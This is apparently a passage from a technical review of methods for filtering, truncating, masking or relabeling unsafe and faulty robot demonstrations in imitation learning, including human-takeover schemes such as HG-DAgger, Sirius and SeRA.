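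The test was easier than a real household would be. The good demonstrations came from an expert, or for Square from an existing dataset, while the failed ones came from beginners, so BED may have partly learned to distinguish the people rather than detect errors. On the Can task, where the same expert recorded both the good demonstrations and the deliberate errors, BED missed 13 of 30, although on Lift it missed none.

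The choice of $m$ affects how much good data the method wastes. If only 15 of 150 demonstrations are faulty but the user sets $m$ to 0.6, BED's target is to discard 60 demonstrations, at least 45 of which are good.

The bigger safety problem is that BED detects unusual behavior, not harm. If most users let the refrigerator door slam, the few who close it gently would count as inconsistent.

### Good in Bad: scoring each subtask

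Good in Bad (GiB), which Sojib and colleagues published in May 2026, adds a second stage to BED so that a bad demonstration can still contribute its good parts. BED first produces a good-or-bad weight for each demonstration and a network that turns every recorded state into a feature vector $z$. GiB then splits each demonstration into subtasks. In simulation, configuration files supply the boundaries, while on the real robot a script sets them using cues such as the gripper opening or the hand rising above a set height.

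For each subtask, GiB collects the feature vectors from the demonstrations that BED marked as good, and computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The covariance records how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. The algorithm then measures how unusual a state is by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

$$d(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)} .$$

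Suppose there are only two features, the gripper's height above the table and its sideways offset from a mug. (The real features are learned and have no such simple meaning.) In good demonstrations, the height averages 10 cm with a standard deviation of 4 cm, the sideways offset averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, and the two are uncorrelated. A gripper 6 cm too high has a distance of $6/4=1.5$. A gripper 2 cm off to the side has a distance of $2/0.5=4$, which is larger because people rarely approach the mug off-center.

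GiB averages this distance over every step of a subtask, ranks the subtasks across the whole dataset, and removes the $\rho$ with the highest scores. It also scores the demonstrations that BED accepted, so it can catch a local failure in an otherwise good recording.

Averaging can hide a short accident. Suppose a subtask of 100 steps has a distance of 1.5 on 95 steps and 15 on the five steps in which the gripper hits the mug, for an average of about 2.2. A harmless but unusual way of doing the subtask, with a steady distance of 2.5, would be removed first.

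A mistake and the harm it causes can also fall into different subtasks. If a user grips a mug badly by the rim and it slips out on the way to the drawer, the drop makes the placing subtask look bad, while the grip that caused it may look normal enough to keep. The same delay probably spoiled segment filtering on the navigation benchmarks. Splitting by subtask should help when the mistake and its consequence are close together, as when someone slams a door.

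### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Sojib and colleagues recruited five people aged 31 to 61, with no gaming or technical background, to control a simulated arm with a SpaceMouse, a three-dimensional joystick. Each gave 10 to 20 demonstrations. Policies trained on the beginners' data often failed every trial, so the researchers mixed 20 or 30 of these demonstrations with 30 or 40 from an expert. They trained Diffusion Policy, a widely used method, on each edited dataset. In the table of success rates, "known bad removed" means the researchers dropped every demonstration they knew to be faulty.

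| Task | Nothing removed | Known bad removed | BED | GiB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (2 subtasks) | 34% | 45% | 45% | 49% |
| Mug (3 subtasks) | 73% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Coffee (2 subtasks) | 73% | 81% | 74% | 76% |
| Kitchen (7 subtasks) | 79% | 77% | 87% | 87% |
| Mean | 65% | 71% | 71% | 73% |

Removing faulty data clearly helped on Square, but keeping the good subtasks added little. The means for GiB and BED differ by two points, which is within the variation between training runs. Sojib and colleagues argue that GiB helps most on complex tasks, where data are scarce, but on Kitchen, the longest task, BED did equally well even though it discards whole demonstrations.

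The 70 demonstrations for Square contain at most 140 subtasks, and GiB did best when it removed 40 of them. Dropping all 30 beginners' demonstrations would remove up to 60. GiB therefore kept roughly 100 subtasks instead of 80, and the policy's success rate was four points higher. Removing more than 40 subtasks made the dataset too small, while removing fewer left too many errors in it. Finding the best number required training and testing a policy at each setting, which is awkward for a household robot if the untested policies may be unsafe.

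The differences were much larger on a real Franka arm. The task was to pick up a piece of broccoli, put it in an open drawer and close the drawer.

| Data | Pick up | Place | Close | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 20% | 75% | 35% | 15% |
| Good demonstrations only | 45% | 85% | 55% | 15% |
| BED | 55% | 95% | 70% | 45% |
| GiB | 78% | 98% | 93% | 70% |

GiB's policy completed the task in 28 of 40 trials, against 18 of 40 for BED. These results favor removing only the faulty part, but there is some doubt about whether that explains GiB's advantage, because the policy trained on just the 40 good demonstrations succeeded in only 3 of 20 trials. That is 30 percentage points below BED, a larger gap than the 25 points between GiB and BED. If BED had identified the faulty demonstrations perfectly, it would have trained on the same 40 demonstrations, so either it kept a different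 set or training varies a good deal from run to run.

The faulty demonstrations on the real arm were also staged. Two of the researchers imitated common user errors, because letting beginners make real ones with a physical robot would have been risky. Staged errors did less damage than real ones on most of the Layman tasks and may be easier or harder to detect.

### Recoveries and repeated attempts

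Sojib and colleagues show one coffee-making demonstration in which the user nudges a fallen coffee pod upright. The distance peaks at that moment, because hardly any other demonstration contains such a state, and then falls over the next 200 steps as the user returns to the normal course of the task. They suggest that the direction of change could be used to identify recoveries automatically, with a rise marking an error and a fall marking a correction.

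GiB doesn't do this yet. It uses only the average, so a long recovery raises a subtask's score and makes removal more likely. That could hurt training, because recoveries are the part of a faulty demonstration that a clone can least easily learn elsewhere. A possible compromise is to delete only the subtask's steps up to the peak distance. This would need care on contact tasks, where the distance might fall just because the arm has pushed an obstacle out of the way.

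Retrying a step also causes a problem, because GiB requires every demonstration to have the same number of subtasks in the same order. If a user grasps, drops and grasps again, the script may count the second grasp as the next subtask, in which case GiB compares everything after it with the wrong reference data.

### SCIZOR: removing single steps

SCIZOR, Zhang and colleagues' method, needs no subtask boundaries. It scores each two-second window by subtracting the predicted progress from the elapsed time. The project's website shows examples of what the filter catches, including a dropped bowl, a failed grasp of a mug, a book stuck against its holder, a long pause behind a cereal box, and an arm moving back and forth aimlessly.

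SCIZOR also removes duplicates. It converts short stretches of images and actions into vectors, clusters similar vectors, and deletes near-duplicates within each cluster. This keeps common behavior from crowding out rare behavior, much as Pomerleau's replacement rule kept straight roads from crowding out curves.

Removing duplicates can make the clone less safe, though, because it reduces the majority's share of the data. Suppose 95 demonstrators stop short of a glass in nearly the same way, and five knock it over in five different ways. If deduplication reduces the 95 demonstrations to 10, the unsafe share rises from 5% to a third, and the clone knocks the glass over correspondingly more often. This is harmless only if the progress filter removes the five accidents. BED and GiB are based on the opposite assumption, that rare behavior is probably bad.

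Zhang and colleagues compared policies trained on the filtered data with policies trained on everything:

| Data | Kind of recording | Gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RoboMimic | Human demonstrations in simulation | 5.4 points |
| OXE-Magic-Soup | A mixture of large robot datasets | 8.1 points |
| Sirius-Fleet | Real robot rollouts with human corrections | 32.9 points |

Zhang and colleagues' main result, a 15.4% improvement, is an average across datasets. More than two-thirds of it comes from Sirius-Fleet, which consists largely of a robot's own attempts rather than human demonstrations. Without that dataset, the average gain is under seven points. On the Sirius-Fleet tasks, gains ranged from 8 points for putting a cup in a holder to 48 for putting a mug on a plate. SCIZOR also beat uniform removal of data by 16.1 points on average, so the benefit comes from which steps it removes,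 not from the smaller dataset.

Comparisons with coarser filters suggest that removing only the faulty parts helps more when quality varies within a demonstration. DemInf, which scores whole demonstrations by how strongly their actions depend on their states, did slightly better than SCIZOR on RoboMimic, where the data come in predefined quality tiers, so a demonstration tends to be good or bad throughout. On Sirius-Fleet, where control passes between a policy and a person, SCIZOR beat DemInf by 19.2 points. SCIZOR also beat Re-Mix, which adjusts the weights of whole datasets, by 3.5 points on the robot mixture.

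That pattern makes sense, but the methods differ both in how they score data and in how much they remove at a time. A cleaner test would be to average SCIZOR's own scores over each demonstration and remove whole demonstrations based on those averages.

### Slow, careful motion

A progress score can rate a careful demonstration as an incompetent one. Slow motion is one of the main categories that SCIZOR flags, and an example on the project's website shows a gripper slowly approaching a bowl. The score does not distinguish between users who move slowly because the controls are confusing and those who do so to avoid hitting a glass next to the bowl.

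Suppose a careful user moves at half the usual speed. In a two-second window, the model predicts one second's worth of progress, so the score is $2-1=1$. A failed grasp makes no progress and scores 2. Dropping the bowl may undo earlier progress, giving a prediction of −1 and a score of 3. A threshold of 1.5 would keep the careful approach and remove both failures, while a threshold of 0.8 would remove all three. Lowering the threshold to delete more data therefore makes the filter more likely to remove careful motion.

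The model judges whether a demonstrator is too slow by comparison with the others, because it learns from the same recordings what normally happens in two seconds. If everyone slows down near the glass, the slow approach looks normal there. If 30 people slow down and 70 don't, the 30 look deficient. Deleting their steps leaves only fast approaches, and the clone learns never to slow down. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the method assumes progress rises steadily with time. In many tasks progress is uneven. The last two centimeters of an insertion, for example, may take as long as the 30 before them.

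### Successful episodes that are still unsafe

BED, GiB and SCIZOR are designed to raise the success rate, and their experiments don't count collisions, drops or excessive force. Two projects done in simulation check successful demonstrations directly for these problems, but their demonstrators are policies trained by reinforcement learning, not people.

In *MANISKILL-HAB*, Shukla, Tao and Su (2024) simulate a wheeled robot with one arm that tidies an apartment and handles groceries. Their software turns each episode into a list of events, such as touching the object, grasping it, dropping it or colliding too much. When the task is to pick up an object, they keep an episode only if the robot succeeds without dropping the object and its total collision force stays under 5,000 newtons.

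That limit applies to force summed over time steps, so a separate limit on peak force is also needed. An episode lasts up to 200 steps, so a robot could press on the furniture with 24 newtons throughout and pass, with a total of 4,800. It could also pass with a single blow of 4,800 newtons, which would severely damage most kitchens.

Shukla and colleagues also tested whether a clone inherits the behavior that the filter selects. When putting groceries away, their trained policies sometimes released an object close to its target and sometimes dropped it from more than 15 cm away. The researchers built three datasets, each with 500 demonstrations per object, and counted how often the clones placed or dropped objects. The last two columns give drops as a share of the episodes that ended in a proper placement or a drop.

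| Demonstrations | Success, training apartments | Drops, training apartments | Drops, new apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper placements only | 46% | 24% | 28% |
| Half of each | 50% | 63% | 59% |
| Drops only | 49% | 69% | 74% |

Filtering out every drop cut the clone's drop rate by more than half but slightly lowered its success rate. The clone still dropped the object about a quarter of the time, although it had never seen a demonstration of a drop. Shukla and colleagues note that opening a gripper requires setting only one number, while placing an object requires coordinating seven joints, so dropping is probably easier to learn. A clone that opens the gripper slightly too early drops the object instead of placing it. Sojib and Begum describe the same early release in beginners.

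### DiscoDemo's contact filter

In *DISCODEMO* (October 2026), Park, Kim and colleagues give the clearest figures on how often success and safety do not coincide. They started from 20 human demonstrations per task and used reinforcement learning in simulation to generate thousands of new ones for a Franka arm. The tasks included putting a banana in a bowl and inserting a peg into a board.

Two measures were meant to make these demonstrations gentle. During training, a penalty discouraged unwanted contact and excessive insertion force. Afterwards, a filter discarded failures and any successful episode that broke a safety rule. One rule rejected an episode if the force of unwanted contact exceeded 50 newtons at any step or stayed above 20 newtons for 150 milliseconds. Contact between the fingers and the object didn't count, since the robot had to hold the object.

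Insertion needs a more careful rule, because a peg normally touches the sides of its hole. A jammed peg, by contrast, pushes along its own axis. Park and colleagues therefore ignore the first 5 newtons of axial force and the first 15 of sideways force, and limit what remains:

$$\sqrt{\max(F_{\text{axial}}-5,\,0)^2+\max(F_{\text{side}}-15,\,0)^2}\leq 15 .$$

The rule allows up to 20 newtons of purely axial force or 30 newtons of purely sideways force. An episode with 17 newtons of axial force and 24 newtons of sideways force has excesses of 12 and 9 newtons, which puts it exactly at the limit.

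Without the penalty, only 31% of the successful banana episodes and 24% of the successful peg episodes passed the filter. Filtering by success alone would have kept every successful episode. With the penalty, the pass rates rose to 50% and 46%.

The ablation measured the demonstrations that each combination produced. Unwanted contact is force multiplied by time, in newton-seconds.

| Training penalty | Filter | Banana: unwanted contact | Peg: unwanted contact | Peg: movement of the board |
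|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21.3 | 73.0 | 10.5 cm |
| Yes | No | 15.1 | 22.9 | 13.1 cm |
| No | Yes | 8.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 cm |
| Yes | Yes | 6.8 | 1.2 | 5.9 cm |

The filter reduced contact forces more than the penalty did on both tasks, partly because it rejects episodes based on nearly the same forces that the table measures. The penalty increased board movement, with or without the filter, perhaps because a peg can push the board along with forces too small to incur a penalty. In the Layman recordings, a successful demonstration still caused damage by displacing a spoon holder, so a household filter would need to check for displaced objects as well as for force.

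All these measurements describe the training data, not the trained robot. Policies trained on DiscoDemo's data succeeded in 62% of simulated trials and 78% of real ones, compared with 40% and 39% for the best alternatives. But Park and colleagues applied the same filter to every dataset in that comparison, so the gain comes from greater variety in the demonstrations. They don't report how hard the trained policies pressed on things. Given the drops in the ManiSkill-HAB experiment, we can't assume the policies were as gentle as the demonstrations they learned from.

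Filtering out whole trajectories at these pass rates is practical because the simulator can always produce more. To get 3,000 clean peg insertions, the unpenalized generator would need about 12,600 successful ones. A person who recorded 20 successful insertions with the same pass rate would have about five left. Deleting only the forceful steps would keep the approach to the board from the other 15, but those steps are often the insertion itself, so the robot would still have to learn the most important part of the task from the five gentle recordings.

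## Human takeovers: what to do with the moments before them

Once a robot can do part of a task, a person can supervise it instead of recording whole demonstrations. The robot runs its policy while the person watches. When the robot is heading for failure, the person takes control, fixes the problem and hands control back. The computer logs who is in control at every moment, so each takeover marks the approximate time of the mistake, and nobody has to review the recording to find it.

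In a takeover recording, the suspect actions are usually the robot's, and the human's actions are the ones worth copying. The most valuable part of the recording starts at the takeover, whereas truncating an unsafe demonstration keeps the part before the harm.

A person takes over only after noticing trouble, so the robot's mistake came earlier. How much earlier depends on how soon the problem became visible and how fast the person reacted. This matters most for methods that train on some of the robot's own actions.

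### HG-DAgger and Sirius

DAgger needs a person to keep supplying the right action, which is awkward when the robot doesn't respond to their steering. HG-DAgger (for "human-gated"), which Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, lets the person decide when to take over and when to hand back control. It trains on the original demonstrations and the human corrections, and discards everything the robot did by itself. Nobody has to locate the robot's mistake, but all of the robot's good actions are discarded along with it.

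Sirius, a method from 2023, gives human corrections extra weight in training and gives the robot's actions just before a takeover less weight, on the theory that the person had stopped trusting the robot by then.

In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) compared the two rules. They labeled every recorded frame as original demonstration, human correction, one of the 15 frames before a takeover, or other autonomous execution. At 30 frames a second, the 15-frame window covers half a second. When a window overlaps an earlier correction, the frames under human control still count as corrections.

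Each rule then sets how often training draws frames with each label. HG-DAgger draws demonstrations and corrections in proportion to their number. In the version of Sirius that Ai and colleagues used, half of the draws are corrections. If $f_D$ is the share of demonstrations in the whole dataset, the other draws are divided as follows:

$$p_{\text{demo}}=\min(f_D,\,0.5),\qquad p_{\text{before}}=0,\qquad p_{\text{auto}}=0.5-p_{\text{demo}}.$$

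For example, a dataset of 20,000 frames might contain 8,000 from demonstrations, 4,000 from corrections, 600 from the windows before 40 takeovers, and 7,400 from other autonomous execution.

| Rule | Demonstrations | Corrections | 15 frames before a takeover | Other autonomous frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 40% | 20% | 3% | 37% |
| Sirius | 40% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| HG-DAgger | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |

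As the robot collects more rollouts, demonstrations make up less of the dataset, and this version of Sirius gives more weight to the robot's own actions. If demonstrations fell to 20% of the dataset, autonomous frames would make up 30% of the draws.

### The controlled comparison in I3L

Ai and colleagues tested the rules on two simulated tasks. In one, a two-armed robot on wheels opens a refrigerator and picks up a radio. In the other, a single arm puts two strawberries in a bowl. A person decided when to take over and hand back control, but a program with access to the simulator's internal state produced both the demonstrations and the corrections. For each method, they collected four rounds of 25 episodes with that method's own policy and retrained it after every round.

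| Task | Rule | Base policy | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator and radio | Keep everything | 40% | 71% | 86% | 88% |
| Refrigerator and radio | Sirius | 40% | 55% | 68% | 72% |
| Refrigerator and radio | HG-DAgger | 40% | 52% | 72% | 90% |
| Strawberries | Keep everything | 53% | 0.4% | 1% | 11% |
| Strawberries | Sirius | 53% | 71% | 79% | 79% |
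| Strawberries | HG-DAgger | 53% | 76% | 88% | 93% |

HG-DAgger finished first on both tasks. Its two-point lead on the refrigerator task means little, because each figure comes from a single trained policy. In the first two rounds of that task, keeping all the data led by 14 to 19 points. But on the strawberry task, adding the robot's own actions to the training data made the policy nearly useless.

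Ai and colleagues attribute the collapse to the policy imitating the robot's poor behavior. But a policy that copies its own actions should perform about as well as before, so a fall from 53% to 0.4% needs further explanation. One possible explanation is that failures make up a larger share of the frames than of the episodes, because a stuck robot keeps producing frames.

The two tasks also used different kinds of policy. The refrigerator policy started from $\pi_{0.5}$, a large vision-language-action (VLA) model pretrained to turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. The strawberry policy was a much smaller diffusion policy that learned the task from 75 demonstrations. A heavily pretrained policy may tolerate bad data better, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

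The experiment can't show whether the 15-frame window helps, because HG-DAgger drops all autonomous frames and Sirius changes the other weights along with the window. Training a policy on everything except those 15 frames would isolate the effect.

Ai and colleagues then used HG-DAgger on six real-robot tasks, where people made the corrections themselves. Across all eight tasks, average success rose from 26% to 94% after 100 episodes with corrections. Adding 100 full demonstrations instead raised it only to 58%. The time people spent in control per episode fell by 72% between the first round and the fourth. Like most of the earlier robot-arm results, these figures measure task completion, not safety.

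### Action chunks that cross a change of control

Training a policy to predict action chunks can reintroduce discarded actions, as in the earlier braking example. Ai and colleagues filter chunks by their first frame. They drop a chunk that starts before a takeover, even if it ends with human actions, and keep one that starts late in a correction, even though its last actions are the robot's.

A 50-frame correction provides 50 starting points for chunks. With 16-step chunks, 15 of the 50 contain robot actions, which make up 15% of all the actions in the 50 chunks. With the larger policy's 30-step chunks, 29 contain robot actions, which make up 29% of the total. This leak is milder than the one in the braking example because it comes after the person has fixed the problem, when the robot is usually in a good state again.

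The start of a correction may be a bigger concern. On the real wheeled robot, control shifts gradually from the policy's commands to the person's over the first two seconds of a takeover. Those frames count as human corrections, but the earliest may mostly record the motion the person was trying to stop.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) stores each correction as a separate trajectory, so no training example crosses a change of control. A 50-frame correction therefore provides only 35 complete 16-step chunks, and a correction shorter than a chunk provides none. *AutoIntervene* also discards corrections from rollouts that ended in failure.

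Masking avoids the leak and most of the loss. In *Old Experience, New Lessons*, Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) mask everything in a chunk after the human actions at its start. Compared with using only chunks that were human throughout, masking raised average success from 88% to 92% on five simulated tasks with a programmed teacher. On a real tomato-picking robot with a human teacher, it raised successes from 8 to 12 out of 20. The real-robot difference could easily be due to chance, but masking did at least as well on all five simulated tasks, including when every method trained on the same fixed dataset.

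### HELP: cutting up the robot's own rollouts

HG-DAgger becomes more wasteful as the policy improves, because a good policy needs few corrections and produces a lot of good behavior. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, try to keep that good behavior. In their setup, two people supervise twelve robots. One walks among the robots, orders takeovers and resets the equipment. The other makes the corrections remotely through a virtual-reality headset.

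A model called VLAC-CUT divides the robots' own rollouts into four types of segment. Progress segments move the task forward, idle segments achieve little, failure-inducing segments make things worse, and recovery segments bring the robot back from an error. Training uses the progress and recovery segments, together with the human corrections and the original demonstrations.

Zhai and colleagues cut successful rollouts too, because a policy trained on corrections learns to recover from its mistakes and often succeeds after several failed attempts. If it then trains on those whole episodes, it learns to make the mistakes as well as fix them.

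VLAC-CUT is a vision-language model that estimates how complete a task is at each moment of a video. The estimate can fall, even below zero if the scene becomes worse than at the start. Suppose it rises from 0 to 40, stays there while the gripper hovers, falls to 15 when the robot drops an object, returns to 40 as the robot picks it up, and then climbs to 100. The hovering and the drop are cut, but the pickup is kept so that the policy can learn to recover from a drop without learning to drop things.

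For the model's training and test data, annotators marked about 375,000 progress points at selected moments in robot videos. The videos include failed grasps, dropped objects and recoveries that the researchers recorded for this purpose. The researchers also built artificial examples in which progress reverses, so that the model wouldn't simply learn to rate later frames as closer to completion.

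On 3,515 held-out recordings, VLAC-CUT's progress estimates were off by 7.6 points on average, compared with 12.4 for the best alternative, a general-purpose model that saw the frames in order. VLAC-CUT was much less accurate at spotting setbacks, which matter most for safety. Zhai and colleagues ranked the transitions between annotated moments by how strongly each model predicted a decrease in progress, then calculated average precision, which is 100% if all the real decreases come first. VLAC-CUT scored 39%, the best alternative 22%, and the weakest ones about 9%. For increases, which are far more common, VLAC-CUT scored 96%.

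Depending on the threshold, the cut therefore probably leaves in many harmful segments or removes good ones. The benchmark also doesn't measure how close the cuts come to the right frame. Like GiB, VLAC-CUT can keep a bad grasp if the drop it causes comes later.

Even so, the retained segments seem to have helped. Zhai and colleagues compared policies trained with and without them on four laboratory tasks. Within each round, both policies used the same corrections and the same starting policy. In the second round, that starting policy had already been trained partly on retained segments.

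| Task | Base policy | Round 1, corrections only | Round 1, with segments | Round 2, corrections only | Round 2, with segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaker into refrigerator | 20% | 35% | 45% | 60% | 80% |
| Microplate into reader | 30% | 40% | 45% | 60% | 90% |
| Moving four test tubes | 35% | 45% | 55% | 70% | 95% |
| Beaker onto stirrer | 55% | 70% | 90% | – | – |

On average, the gain in success was 2.2 times as large with the segments. These success rates are more relevant to safety than most, because dropping an object counted as a failure on the first three tasks, even if the robot picked it up again, and spilling liquid counted as a failure on both beaker tasks.

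The comparison shows that adding selected robot data to corrections helps, but not that the cutting does. Testing that would require a third policy trained on the same rollouts uncut. *I3L* suggests that such a policy might have done fairly well, because $\pi_{0.5}$, which Zhai and colleagues also used, reached 88% on the refrigerator task with all of its own actions included.

### Late and early takeovers

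HG-DAgger discards all of the robot's actions, so a supervisor's slow reaction can't leave a harmful one in the training data. But a slow reaction does change what the corrections teach. In the earlier braking example, a supervisor who takes over after frame 187 can only soften the collision, so the recording contains no example of avoiding it. Late corrections mostly show how to recover from a dangerous situation. In RaC, a related method, the person first returns the robot to a familiar state and then shows the next step. Early corrections resemble ordinary demonstrations, so they take up the supervisor's time but do little harm.

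Rules that keep some autonomous data but remove a window of frames before each takeover can miss the mistake when the person takes over late. At 30 frames per second, if a person takes over one second after the robot's mistake, a 15-frame window removes only the last half second before the takeover. The mistake and the frames right after it stay in the ordinary autonomous data.

Ai and colleagues don't measure how quickly their operators reacted, so there is no evidence that half a second is enough. The right window probably varies from person to person. In a small study with three operators hanging a mug on a rack, one was in control for 35% of the first round and the other two for about 16%, although all three started with the same policy and instructions. This difference suggests that people judge the need for a takeover quite differently, though it doesn't measure their reaction speed.

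In a two-person arrangement such as HELP's, one person decides when to stop the robot and another corrects it. When the floor operator orders a takeover, the robot drops its planned actions and waits for the remote operator, so the handover doesn't give it more time to make things worse. But Zhai and colleagues also train a model to predict takeovers, using the moments when the floor operator ordered one as examples. If the operator tends to be late, the model will learn to be late too.

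In Tang and Zhi's system, software calls the operator when the current camera images and proposed actions poorly match those in the training data. This removes human reaction time from the decision but adds another delay, because the system waits for several poor matches in a row to avoid false alarms.

### Marking failure as an interval

People may also disagree about when a failure began, even when they can rewatch the recording. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FailPoint-X*, therefore mark an interval instead of a single frame. The interval runs from frame $a$, the earliest at which the failure may have begun, to frame $b$, by which it has certainly happened. Its target length is 10 to 40 frames, or half a second to two seconds at 20 frames a second. Annotating 756 records took 5.4 hours, about 26 seconds each.

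The window in *I3L* is only as long as the shortest of these target intervals. It has to cover uncertainty about the onset as well as the person's reaction time, so it is probably too short for many takeovers.

A simple calculation shows where to cut within such an interval. Suppose the failure is equally likely to begin anywhere between $a$ and $b$, an interval of $w$ frames, and the engineer keeps everything up to $x$ frames after $a$. On average, this keeps $x^2/2w$ bad frames and discards $(w-x)^2/2w$ good ones. If keeping a bad frame does $\lambda$ times as much damage as losing a good one, the total damage is smallest at

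$$x=\frac{w}{1+\lambda}.$$

With equal damage, the best cut is in the middle. With $\lambda=9$ and a 40-frame interval, it is only four frames after $a$.

The same formula can set the window of frames to discard before a takeover. If the mistake comes 0.3 to 1.3 seconds before the person takes over (9 to 39 frames at 30 frames a second) and $\lambda=9$, the best window is 36 frames. It keeps an average of 0.15 bad frames per takeover and discards about 12 good ones. A 15-frame window would discard fewer than one good frame but keep nearly 10 bad ones. Robots can easily produce more autonomous data, so the longer window is better under these assumptions.

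The interval marks the visible failure, such as an object leaving the gripper, so even a cut at $a$ can come after the harmful action.

In *FailPoint-X*, the intervals also determine when takeovers start. Li, Yan and colleagues let a $\pi_{0.5}$ policy fail on simulated household tasks, then restored the simulator to ten random frames within each training interval. From each frame, a person tried to complete the task by remote control. The operator didn't choose when to take over, so there was no reaction delay. Of 2,823 attempts, 2,400 succeeded, and the researchers trained on 2,320 of these successful recoveries. One person did all the annotation and recoveries, so the project doesn't show how much annotators would disagree.

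The next table gives success rates when the policy starts in the middle of a failure that wasn't in its training data, and when it starts the task normally. The failures come from the three easiest of the five difficulty levels, while the normal starts cover all five.

| Further training | From a failure | From a normal start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 43.9% |
| Original demonstrations | 22.5% | 46.2% |
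| Human recoveries only | 51.9% | 14.0% |
| Equal parts of both | 45.3% | 27.5% |

Training on recoveries more than doubled the success rate from failures but cut the rate from normal starts by two-thirds. Part of that loss came from slowness. The operator's controller allowed only small movements, so the policy learned to move slowly and ran out of time in most of its failures. Still, the loss is a reason to keep the original demonstrations in the dataset, as HG-DAgger does.

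Li, Yan and colleagues also trained one policy on the robot's own failed actions, weighted by a learned value function. That policy recovered from 53.5% of the failures, which is too close to 51.9% to count as an improvement.

The experiment doesn't test whether earlier or later takeovers produce better training data. But the recoveries start at ten different points in each interval, so researchers could train one policy on the recoveries that start earlier and another on those that start later, without recording new data.

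### Relabeling instead of discarding

Li, Della Santina and Kober object both to discarding the robot's data and to copying its actions. A camera image from just before a mistake is still a useful example of a situation the robot gets into, and only the action is wrong. Their method, SeRA, therefore keeps the image and replaces the action with one from a later version of the policy, which has learned from more corrections.

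Later policies make mistakes too, so SeRA has two safeguards. It accepts a new action only if at least ten later versions of the policy give similar answers. Within a chunk, it rejects everything from the first disagreement onward. It also doesn't require the policy to match the new action exactly. If the robot originally did $a^r$ and the later policy suggests $\tilde a$, training accepts any action $a$ with

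$$\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert\le\lVert\tilde a-a^r\rVert .$$

For example, if the robot drove straight and the later policy would steer 10 degrees left, SeRA accepts anything from 0 to 20 degrees left. This tolerance makes errors in the new labels less harmful. But the original action always lies on the edge of the accepted range, so SeRA only weakly discourages it, which is a drawback if that action caused an accident.

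Li, Della Santina and Kober tested the method on five simulated tasks with a programmed teacher that always knows the best action. The results below are averages over the five tasks. Each method collected its own data for the first column, and all of them trained on the same recordings for the second.

| Use of the robot's own data | Own data | Same data |
|---|---|---|
| Copy all robot actions | 70% | 80% |
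| Copy all except those just before a takeover (Sirius-style) | 71% | 80% |
| Copy only those from successful episodes | 83% | 89% |
| Discard all chunks that aren't fully human | 88% | 92% |
| Keep partly human chunks, with robot actions masked | 92% | 95% |
| Relabel (SeRA) | 95% | 97% |

Dropping the actions just before a takeover barely improved on copying everything. Mediocre actions elsewhere in the rollouts, which never triggered a takeover, apparently caused most of the damage in these tasks. Discarding all of the robot's actions worked better, as it did by the final round in *I3L*.

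Relabeling helps less than a comparison with plain discarding suggests, because part of the gain comes from masking. Relabeling itself added two or three points in simulation. On the tomato-picking robot, plain discarding succeeded in 8 of 20 trials, masking raised that to 12, and relabeling raised it to 16. All of these methods used the same human corrections and training time, but 20 trials each are too few to measure the benefit precisely.

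Relabeling can also greatly reduce task success. Without the agreement check, success on a three-piece assembly task fell from 99% to 10%. With the check but almost no tolerance around the new actions, it fell to 36%. Masking without relabeling reached 97% on the same task.

The check may also reject many of the labels that matter most for safety. SeRA discards steps where later policies disagree, and they are likely to disagree in the unfamiliar situations just before a failure. If the policies agree on a wrong action, SeRA accepts it. An engineer who relabels the moments before a takeover would need to test those states separately, because a high average success rate could come mostly from better labels in easy states.

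## Keeping the unsafe part as a warning

Deleting unsafe demonstrations also deletes the evidence of which actions are dangerous. Every clone makes some errors, even when it copies only safe demonstrations. Filtering every drop out of the ManiSkill-HAB demonstrations, for example, did not stop the clone from dropping things. Suppose careful drivers steer 10 degrees left around a parked truck. Squared error penalizes a policy equally for steering 7 degrees and for steering 13, although 7 degrees hits the truck and 13 only leaves more room. Of the demonstrations, only those in which drivers steered 7 degrees and hit the truck could teach the policy to err on the wide side.

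There is also a practical reason to keep unsafe recordings. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) point out in *SafeMIL* that they often accumulate naturally, for example from vehicle accidents. Someone with 50 crash recordings and a large unsorted archive can't filter the archive directly, but may be able to use the crashes to find similar driving in it.

Some methods use unsafe examples only to choose which recordings the policy should copy, so the policy still gets no direct signal about which side of the truck is dangerous. Other methods put the unsafe examples, or a cost learned from them, into the policy's loss.

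### Earlier work: SafeDICE and UNIQ

SafeDICE, published in 2023, starts with a small set of unsafe demonstrations and a larger unlabeled set that mixes safe and unsafe ones. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabeled steps comes from unsafe behavior, subtraction gives the distribution of the safe steps:

$$\rho_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=\frac{\rho_{\text{unlabeled}}(s,a)-\alpha\,\rho_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)}{1-\alpha},$$

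where $\rho$ is how often each state–action pair occurs. With $\alpha=0.3$, a pair that makes up 2% of the unlabeled steps and 5% of the unsafe ones makes up about 0.7% of the safe ones. SafeDICE estimates these proportions with a classifier, then clones the unlabeled data with weights that favor safe steps. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, object that real trajectories don't fall neatly into low-cost and high-cost groups, as the method assumes.

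*UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) instead trains a policy to differ as much as possible from the unsafe behavior. It learns a reward that is low for unsafe steps and uses it to estimate the value of each action, including future reward. It then imitates the actions in the unlabeled data, giving more weight to those with a high value for their state. The demonstrators were trained agents, some of which had learned without regard for safety.

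In one test on the navigation task Point-Button, the unlabeled set held 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe trajectories. SafeDICE had an average cost of 114.6, barely below plain cloning's 118.7. UNIQ cut the cost to 19.1, but its total reward was 10.3, versus 29.2 for plain cloning. Hoang and colleagues explain that avoiding the unsafe actions left no high-reward options on this task.

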